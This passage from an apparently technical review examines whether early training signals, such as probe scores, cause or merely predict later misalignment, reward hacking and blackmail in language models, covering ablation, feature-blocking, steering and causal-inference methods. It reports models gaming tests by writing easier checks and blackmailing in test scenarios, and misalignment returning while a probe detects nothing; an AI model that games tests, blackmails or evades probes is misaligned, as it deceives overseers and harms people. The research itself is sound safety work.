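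Granger described several ways the test can mislead, and most of them apply to training runs. An omitted third variable that drives both series can make one seem to cause the other. For example, general coding skill might raise a probe score and, some steps later, the hacking rate. Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide which change came first, because an effect that takes one time step looks simultaneous if researchers record only every second step. The definitions also assume that the series have no trend, but hacking rates and probe scores often climb throughout a run. In Granger's extreme example, two series each grow by a fixed amount per step. The past values of either series then predict the next value perfectly, so no test can determine whether one causes the other. Smooth curves averaged over several runs come close to this case.

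### How noise makes a correlate look like a cause

Noisy measurement of behaviour can make *c* large even when the probe's signal has no influence on later behaviour. Suppose researchers compare many runs at the same step. The true tendency to hack has a variance of 1 across runs, and 90% of each run's deviation from the average carries over to the next checkpoint. The behavioural test measures this tendency with noise of variance 1, while the probe only reflects the same tendency, with noise of variance 0.25.

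The best forecast weights each measurement by its precision, which is 1 divided by its noise variance. That gives 1 for the test and 4 for the probe, and the spread between runs contributes another 1 to the total. The coefficients are therefore

a = 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.15

c = 0.9 × 4/6 = 0.60.

The probe seems four times as important as past behaviour. If the researchers sampled 100 times as many answers, the test's noise variance would fall to 0.01, and the coefficients would become 0.86 and 0.03. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) worked out general conditions under which added noise creates spurious Granger causality, and showed that noise that is small relative to the signal causes only a small distortion.

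A probe of this kind would still be useful as an alarm, because it measures the current tendency more precisely than a small behavioural test does. But lowering the probe score would not necessarily prevent the hacking.

Lasting differences between runs can mislead in another way. *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) showed this for psychological studies that measure the same people repeatedly. If people differ in stable ways, the ordinary cross-lagged equations mix those differences with changes within each person. The results can then be wrong about whether one variable influences another, which direction of influence is stronger, and whether an effect is positive or negative.

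The same could happen with training runs. Suppose each run has a stable level, perhaps set by its data, that varies across runs with a variance of 1. The behaviour and the probe score each equal this level plus independent fluctuations with a variance of 1. Within any run, a rise in the score gives no information about later behaviour. But the regression gives *a* = *c* = 1/3, because both past values help to estimate the run's stable level.

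Hamaker and colleagues' remedy is to give each person, or here each run *i*, its own baseline:

b_(i,t) = average at step t + baseline of run i + deviation.

The analysis gives the probe score its own baseline for each run and applies the lagged equations only to deviations from the baseline. It then tests whether a score that is unusually high for a run precedes behaviour that is unusually bad for that run.

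Psychologists still disagree about when to separate stable differences between people from changes within each person. Hamaker (2023) notes in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* that defenders of the older model, which doesn't separate them, point to theories about long-lasting differences between people. For training runs, the choice depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to predict which runs will go wrong can use stable differences between runs, whatever their cause. A researcher who wants to know whether the signal causes the behaviour needs to look at changes within runs, though an unmeasured factor can still cause the changes in both. An experiment that changes the signal directly gives stronger evidence.

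### Removing a direction at run time or during training

Researchers can remove a direction from a trained model's activations while it answers, or suppress it while the model trains. Removing the reward-hacking directions, steering with the toxic persona feature and repairing answers in Pythia all showed that a model's current behaviour depends on a direction. But a model can come to rely on a direction that had no part in how the behaviour developed, so only suppression during training tests whether the signal leads to the later behaviour.

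Nadaf used the same set of directions in both experiments. They came from the instruction-tuned Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning, so the later misalignment could not have produced them. Fine-tuning on harmful data normally made 27.7% of answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing the original directions only at run time, from a model that was already misaligned, reduced misalignment by 36% (interval 17 to 52%). The directions therefore seem to matter more when the model is learning the behaviour than when it later expresses it, although a weaker run-time method could also explain the difference.

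The procedure succeeded, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf did not test whether the procedure had removed misalignment specifically or the ability to represent a bad character at all. The experiment also used only one model, and the random directions were an imperfect control because they may have carried a smaller share of the model's activity.

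It also does not show that measuring these directions at an early checkpoint would predict later behaviour. Every run began with the same directions, so their presence could not distinguish a run that would go wrong from one that would not. They could be used for prediction only if their activation differed between runs before the behaviour did.

### BLOCK-EM

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a more selective method, which penalises a few internal features for changing in the direction associated with misalignment. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and a sparse autoencoder on layer 20 of its 32 layers, and chose the features in three steps:

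1. They fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice until it was misaligned, and compared its features with those of the original on 44 test prompts. The 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most became candidates.
2. They steered both models with each candidate, and looked for features that could make the original model misaligned and the misaligned model better behaved.
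3. They tried different steering strengths for the best candidates, allowed at most 10% incoherent answers, and kept 20 features.

They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × blocking loss.

For a feature that rises with misalignment, the blocking loss is the square of any increase in its activation over the original model's on the same text. If the activation was 1.0 and is now 1.5, the penalty is 0.25. If it has fallen to 0.7, there is no penalty. For features that fall with misalignment, the loss penalises decreases instead. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

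On 29 prompts not used to choose the features, ordinary fine-tuning on financial advice raised misalignment from 0% to 40%. Misalignment was 21% with the penalty weight λ at 1,000 and 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave a better result. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed close to its level without the penalty.

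The features from financial advice also worked in other domains, such as health, law and careers. Averaged over six domains, a λ of 13,000 cut misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the intended task, which was to give bad advice in that domain, fell by about 4%. The models therefore still learned the narrow task, unlike in Nadaf's experiment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found substantial reductions in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B, using different features for each model. A larger set of 42 features cut misalignment by 95 to 98% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the side effects.

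The controls make it unlikely that just any penalty on the activations would have worked. Penalising 20 random features had no effect. Penalising the 20 features that had changed most, chosen without the steering tests, only partly reduced misalignment, which suggests that many features change along with misalignment without driving it. Randomly swapping the directions of the penalties also weakened the effect, as did penalising only the features that should rise or only those that should fall. Misalignment dropped sharply once the penalty covered about 13 features, but the three features added just before the drop did little on their own.

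The protection faded when training continued. After two epochs with λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned, even though the blocking loss stayed near zero. A probe on the 20 features would have detected almost nothing while the behaviour returned.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu investigated how the misalignment returned. It still returned when they froze the later layers, so it did not require changes to those layers. But when they replaced the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model at each token as the model wrote it, misalignment fell to 0%, so the signal was still passing through layer 20 in some other form. They searched that layer again and found more features that could steer the behaviour, with about 60% of the first set's average effect. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower in longer runs.

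This is good evidence that the features help produce misalignment during a typical short fine-tuning run, and equally good evidence that training can produce it without them. Researchers found these features, like the toxic persona feature, by studying a model that was already misaligned, so the features could give a warning only in later runs. The transfer to other domains makes such a warning plausible, but the study did not test whether the features' early activation predicts how misaligned a model becomes.

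### Preventive steering

Preventive steering takes what looks like the opposite approach. It adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning, then takes it away when training ends:

h′ = h + εv,

where *h* is the model's activations at one layer, *v* is the direction, also called a persona vector, and ε is the strength. Since the added vector already supplies the trait, training has less reason to build it into the weights. The idea comes from the *Persona Vectors* work described earlier.

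Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested preventive steering on Qwen2.5 7B with training answers written to be evil. Ordinary fine-tuning produced an evil score of 91.7 out of 100, and preventive steering at a strength of 2 reduced it to 33.3. Adding a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and adding the vector for sycophancy left 95%. Preventive steering also weakened the learning of a harmless habit. When the same answers were in capital letters, the steered model learned to use capitals only about half as much as the unsteered one.

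To find out why the method works, the researchers measured how training pushed the activations. Without steering, training pushed them towards the evil direction, while with steering it pushed them away, because the added vector supplied more of the trait than was needed to fit the data. By the end, the steered model's own activations were further from evil than at the start. Preventive steering therefore trains the model to counteract the signal as well as blocking it.

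Grant and colleagues also changed the push directly, without adding a vector. Over one epoch on the evil data, forcing the push away from evil gave a score of 0.5, compared with 90.0 normally. Forcing it towards evil on harmless data gave 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had no effect. This is strong evidence that the evil direction can drive the trait, although forcing the push towards evil also made many answers incoherent. But deleting the part of the push along the evil direction left the score at 89.6, so the trait could form without being pushed directly along that direction.

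The sign of the steering also matters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a Qwen2.5 model away from a misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 50% across three runs with different seeds, while steering with random directions did not increase it. Training may compensate for whatever steering adds or subtracts, and the compensation would remain once the steering stops. That would also explain why preventive steering, which adds the direction during training, has the opposite effect. A developer who saw the signal rising and steered against it during training could therefore make the finished model more misaligned.

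Steering may also change more than the intended trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) applied steering to hallucination in three models, and the trait score stayed at 70% or above even at the highest strength. The success rate of harmful requests changed much more, falling from 72.3 to 4.4% in Qwen2.5 7B. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects on safety, and in Llama 3.1 8B it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2 to 11.9%. These are single runs, but they show that a change in behaviour after steering does not prove that the direction represents only the trait it is named after.

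### What a null result would mean

If researchers suppress an early signal during training and the behaviour still appears, the signal may have only reflected the behaviour, not caused it. But the experiments above suggest two other explanations. The behaviour may have developed by another route, as it did in BLOCK-EM's longer runs, or the suppression may have acted in the wrong place. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the updates to certain weights, instead of from the activations, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the change. That experiment alone might have led researchers to conclude that the directions were irrelevant.

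A null result is informative only if researchers confirm that the signal stayed low, check whether another feature has taken over its role, and use a behavioural test sensitive enough to detect a partial reduction. Repeating the experiment with different lengths of training would also help. If the behaviour appears later than usual, the signal probably contributes to it but isn't necessary for it. If the behaviour appears on schedule while the signal stays low and no other feature has replaced it, the signal more likely reflects the behaviour than causes it.

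A signal that only reflects the later behaviour could still warn of it, but using the signal in training is riskier. If training penalises the signal, a low reading may show only that the penalty has lowered it, not that the behaviour has become less likely.

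## Separating an early signal from the accumulation of later training

Even a signal that helps cause a behaviour may be a poor predictor of the finished model's behaviour, because training continues after the probe is applied. Later updates can strengthen what the probe found at an early checkpoint, erase it, or change how the model represents it.

### What the remaining updates can change

The final weights are the early weights plus every later update:

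W_T = W_t + u_(t+1) + u_(t+2) + … + u_T.

In the simplest kind of training, each update is

u_s = −η_s × (gradient of the loss on batch *s*, at weights W_(s−1)),

where η_s is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The early weights are one term in the sum, but they also influence every later update, because the gradient depends on the weights the model has at that moment.

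Someone who knew the remaining data, their order, the settings and every random draw could compute the final weights W_T exactly from the checkpoint's weights W_t, but only by running the rest of the training. For most training methods, they would also need the running averages of past gradients from the checkpoint. When the rest of training is unknown, the best possible forecast is an average over all the ways it could continue. An early reading therefore predicts the final model only to the extent that the rest of training is known or makes little difference.

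The early weights are a sum of earlier updates, so a monitor that measures only later change will miss the effects of those updates. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed them in models that were already misaligned.

Frankle and colleagues trained copies of a network from a shared starting point and found that the order of the remaining data sometimes makes little difference. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with a 110-layer image-recognition network. The later the copies separated, the lower the loss stayed along the straight line between the finished networks. But differences in the curvature of the loss along that line became relatively more important as training went on, so copies that perform equally well can still differ in other ways.

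Different runs may also change a model in similar ways, which is why an existing run was the best predictor in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*. In 17 of 18 held-out runs, it beat a regression that combined all the signals from before reinforcement learning and was fitted to the new run's own results. The existing run's results reflected some of the effects of later training that the starting model's signals did not capture.

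### One starting model, many outcomes

*SimHack* shows how much later training can affect reward hacking. Researchers at Google and the University of Illinois trained small Qwen3 models on programming problems in 325 runs with 33 different recipes. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function that would test the solution but never showed it, so the model could write its own, easier test. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

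Models with identical starting weights reached this point at very different times, depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem. They reached it earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orders. Sampling more answers also made them reach it earlier, probably because they found the hack sooner. If 1% of answers to a problem are hacks, a sample of 16 has a 15% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 64 has a 47% chance.

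To forecast the onset before a run starts, the researchers built a simulator that ignores the model's weights and activations. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else. At every simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities and updates their log-odds:

new shift = old shift + η × (A × old shift + b).

The shift is how far training has moved the log-odds from their starting value, and η follows the learning rate. The simulator calculates *A* and *b* from the answers it has just drawn, using effects it learned from real runs. For example, rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacks on other problems more likely.

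The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then used it to forecast the median onset for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model, and compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each recipe. The average error was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset across the eight recipes was 0.85. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of the other five was less accurate, with an average error of 23.5%, which shows how much the onset varies between runs of the same recipe. Both methods had an error of exactly zero for one recipe, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

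All eight recipes started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, so no probe on that model could have ranked them. A probe on an early checkpoint of each run might rank them, because the recipes would already have changed the weights in different ways. *SimHack* would be a strong baseline for such a probe.

The researchers also used the simulator to choose four new problem orders that it predicted would delay hacking. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. Fitting the simulator took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the simulator saves computation when a developer wants to compare more than a few recipes. However, it needs earlier runs with the same problems and a reliable way to recognise hacks, so it cannot predict the onset of a hack that nobody has seen.

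### Does an early change survive?

Another way to study accumulated effects is to make a known change early and see what later training does to it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* describes a shortcut called grafting. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on synthetic documents, for example news articles about an invented AI company, and save the resulting change in weights, Δ. They then add Δ to a finished version of the original model:

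W_graft = W_post + Δ = W_base + Δ + (W_post − W_base).

The right-hand side treats post-training as a fixed sum of updates, but in real training the early change Δ would have altered those updates. Comparing a grafted model with one that was post-trained after the change shows how much this matters.

The researchers made this comparison with 120-billion-parameter Nemotron models. The models' developers had trained one version on documents about good values before post-training, and a control version on ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario:

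| Stage | Control | Trained early on values | Control with the change grafted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 19% | 0% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

A test of the early checkpoint would have suggested that the model never blackmails, but the finished model blackmailed in almost a third of cases. Some benefit remained after reinforcement learning, where the difference of 12.5 percentage points is too large to be chance with 400 samples per model. The difference of 5.5 points after fine-tuning could be chance. The first row comes from the developers' own tests, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little. The grafted model's low rates don't show that its values would last through further training, because the researchers added the change after post-training and never trained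 it further.

Whether a change survives also depends on the kind of change and on the training that follows. After training on documents about an invented company and then on 200,000 examples of instructions and other tasks, Qwen3 14B still assigned a probability of about 95% to the company and its products being real, compared with 53% for a control.

In another experiment, they added such beliefs to the released Qwen3 14B, then trained it to hide an unwanted habit that the documents had also taught it. The belief stood at 97% before this training. It was still 94% when the model learned from both good and bad answers, but fell to 34% when it learned by imitating example answers. Part of that fall may come from a change in how the model answers such questions, because its belief in real people and places also fell, from 91% to 69%. A reading taken before the concealment training would have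 been the same in both cases.

The same update can also have different effects when added to different weights. Training the released model on bad medical advice made 15.0% of its answers misaligned. Applying the same training to the pretrained model, then adding the resulting weight change to the released model, produced only 0.13%. Tripling this change raised the rate to 15.8%. The change carried the misalignment but had a much weaker effect on the released model, so measuring its size alone would have given a poor forecast.

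### Has the property changed, or only its coordinates?

If a frozen probe's accuracy falls during later training, the model may have lost the property, or it may now store it along a different direction, as in the earlier two-activation example. A change of direction need not affect the model's output. Suppose a network has two neurons, and the first is active when a statement is true. Swapping the neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. But a probe that reads only the first neuron now fails, because the second neuron carries that information instead.

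*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) found real differences of this kind between image-recognition networks trained from different random starts. Reordering one network's neurons kept the loss low along the straight line between the two networks' weights, and the same reordering worked at every stage of training. This suggests that neurons largely keep their roles within a run but have different roles in different runs, which would help explain why directions transfer better between checkpoints of one run than between seeds.

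Using frozen and refitted probes together helps to separate the possibilities:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Most likely explanation | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | the old direction still carries the information | whether the model uses it |
| fails | works | the coordinates have changed | whether the new probe reads the same property or something related to it |
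| fails | fails | the information has faded | whether a nonlinear probe or more labels would recover it |
| works | fails | the refit went wrong | whether there were too few labels or the wrong settings |

Results are often less clear-cut, as when refitting recovered only about half of the lost accuracy for Ravulapalli and Chadha.

The grafting experiments provide a useful control for frozen probes. On ordinary statements, such as translations and comparisons of numbers, the AUROC of truth probes from the unmodified Qwen3 14B fell from 0.978 to 0.949 in grafted models and to 0.899 in models trained directly on the synthetic documents. For Llama 3.3 70B, AUROC fell less, from 0.982 to 0.979 and 0.939 respectively. The documents gave no reason to reassess translations or numbers, so these losses probably reflect a change in the coordinates that represent truth or general damage to the models.

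On statements about whether people, places and companies exist, AUROC for Qwen fell further, from 0.84 to 0.75 in grafted models and 0.65 in directly trained ones. Part of this drop may reflect a real change in belief, which a working truth probe should register, because the directly trained models had started to treat fictional things as real and gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of existing. Using frozen probes on both ordinary statements and existence statements can therefore separate changed beliefs from general drift better than using them on one kind alone. The study did not report refitted probes, which would have shown how much of the loss on ordinary statements came from a shift in the model's internal coordinates.

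Refitting the probe is less reliable when the labels come from the model's own behaviour, as in the Sokoban study, because the labels change as the behaviour does. A researcher could avoid this by running unrelated texts through both checkpoints, estimating how the activations have changed, and applying the same change to the old probe direction. If the adjusted direction works where the original fails, the model's activations have shifted in general. If only a refitted probe works, the representation of the property has changed in a way that the rest of the activations have not.

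### Two unrelated curves that rise together

Accumulation also creates misleading correlations between quantities that rise steadily during training. In this invented example, a probe score and a hacking rate follow separate rules over 20 checkpoints. The score is twice the checkpoint number, alternately plus and minus 1. The rate is three times the checkpoint number, plus 1 for two checkpoints and then minus 1 for two:

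| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 11 | … | 39 |
| Hacking rate (%) | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 19 | … | 59 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.99, although neither rule depends on the other. Comparing the changes from one checkpoint to the next, called differencing, removes the steady trend. The score changes by 0, 4, 0, 4 and so on, and the rate by 3, 1, 3, 5. The correlation between the two sets of 19 changes is −0.08.

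Comparing runs at the same step also removes the trend, because the trend adds the same amount to every run. At checkpoint 10, it adds 20 to each run's score and 30 to its rate. If four runs have scores of 19, 19, 21 and 21 and rates of 29, 31, 29 and 31, the correlation between score and rate is zero.

Differencing is less reliable when growth speeds up or slows down, because the changes themselves then share a trend. It also makes noise more prominent, since the difference between two independent measurements has twice the noise variance of either. Comparing runs at the same step avoids both problems but requires many runs. Differencing would be a quick first check on the correlation that Beigi and colleagues found between their coding score and misaligned answers.

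### Branching from one checkpoint

The most direct way to isolate the effect of one period of training is to copy a checkpoint and change only what happens next, as Beigi and colleagues did with their rewards. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a strict version, in which the researchers continue each checkpoint as two copies that start with the same weights and running averages and see the same batches in the same order. In one copy, they triple the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, for 200 steps and then restore it. They repeat this three times per checkpoint with different batches.

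Before measuring anything, the researchers run the unchanged copy twice and require the two results to match bit for bit. Equal accuracy would not be enough, because two models can diverge and still round to the same score. Without this check, ordinary randomness in the hardware could look like an effect of the intervention.

Branching can also show the upper limit on how well any early probe could predict the outcome. Suppose researchers take a checkpoint from each of two runs and continue each one three times with different data orders. Copies of the first end with hacking rates of 10, 20 and 30%, and copies of the second with 50, 60 and 70%. The variance of all six rates is about 467, of which 400 comes from the difference between the two averages. A probe gives the same reading for every copy of a checkpoint, so it can account for at most 400/467, or 86%, of the variation. With so few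 copies, this estimate of the limit is too high on average, because chance also moves the averages apart. Repeating this at several training steps would show when the outcome becomes settled. The limit holds only for the kinds of later training that the researchers tried.

### Difference-in-differences across checkpoints

Branching requires new training, but researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of one period from existing checkpoints. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, adapted difference-in-differences, a method from economics, to find out how much training on a group of texts improves a model's predictions of those texts. A model improves on texts it has never seen as well, so the method subtracts that general improvement:

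effect = (trained texts after − trained texts before) − (unseen texts after − unseen texts before).

If the average log-probability of the trained texts rises from −100 to −80, while that of the unseen texts rises from −102 to −90, the effect is 20 − 12 = 8. The two groups don't have to be equally difficult, but they must follow parallel trends: the trained texts would have improved as much as the unseen ones if the model hadn't trained on them. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

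Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia, using about 14,300 training texts, 2,000 unseen texts and 96 checkpoints from the first pass through the data. Every group of texts left an immediate trace, but many of these traces were no longer statistically detectable by the end of the pass. The last groups left the strongest traces. The researchers suspect the learning rate explains this, because large early steps overwrite older information while small late steps preserve it. Traces were stronger and lasted longer in larger models.

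An early checkpoint can therefore contain traces of recent training data that the final model has lost. A probe that detects these traces would work well on that checkpoint but predict little about the final model's behaviour. However, the study measured average memorisation, and a broad behaviour may last longer than traces of particular texts.

The method is harder to apply to behaviour, because training on some questions can change the answers to all the others, as in emergent misalignment. No group of questions within a run would then be unaffected, so researchers would have to compare runs that received the data during a certain period with runs that did not. The parallel-trends assumption can also fail when a rate approaches 0 or 100%, because the rate then has little room to move.

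### When the measurement changes the training

Developers often respond to what they see while monitoring a training run, for example by adding safety data when a probe score rises. The score then predicts both the intervention and the model's final behaviour, and the intervention affects later scores. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) discusses the same problem for patients with HIV. A patient's count of certain immune cells influences whether they receive the drug AZT, and earlier doses affect that count.

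Ignoring the score makes the treatment look worse than it is, because runs in trouble receive it more often. But including the score in an ordinary regression can also bias the estimate, because it removes the part of the treatment's effect that comes from lowering later scores. It can also create an apparent effect where none exists if an unmeasured factor influences both the score and the outcome.

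Marginal structural models describe what would happen if every run received a given sequence of treatments. A common way to estimate them is to weight each run by the inverse of the probability that it would receive the treatment it actually received. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, warn against confusing the model with this method of estimating it. An invented example with 200 runs and one decision shows how the weights work:

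| Probe score | Safety data added? | Runs | Misaligned at the end | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | yes | 80 | 30% | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| High | no | 20 | 50% | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| Low | yes | 20 | 5% | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| Low | no | 80 | 10% | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |

The safety data reduced misalignment, but the unweighted rates make them look harmful, since 25% of the treated runs and 18% of the untreated ones end up misaligned. When the runs are weighted so that each row counts as 100 runs, the rates become 17.5% and 30%. Comparing runs with similar scores would give the same answer for a single decision, but may not when decisions are repeated. Weighting still works in that case if the analyst multiplies the probabilities from each step.

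To keep a few unusual runs from dominating, Robins and colleagues recommend stabilised weights:

weight = product over steps of P(treatment | past treatments) / P(treatment | past treatments and measurements).

They also treat dropping out of a study as another treatment, which would let researchers account for runs that developers stopped early, before anyone observed the model's final behaviour.

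The method fails if some measurement always leads to the same treatment, a limitation that matters for automated training. If a developer stops every run with a score above 0.8, no similar runs continue, and weighting cannot make up for the missing ones. A developer could solve this by ignoring a few alarms at random, where that is safe. The analysis also requires a record of everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcome, including a researcher's informal impression that a run looked wrong.

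No study of checkpoints appears to have used marginal structural models. The closest work is *CausalMix* (2026), which uses past training runs to estimate how different data mixtures affect a model's performance. But each run has one mixture, chosen before training begins, so the method does not account for developers changing the data in response to a probe.
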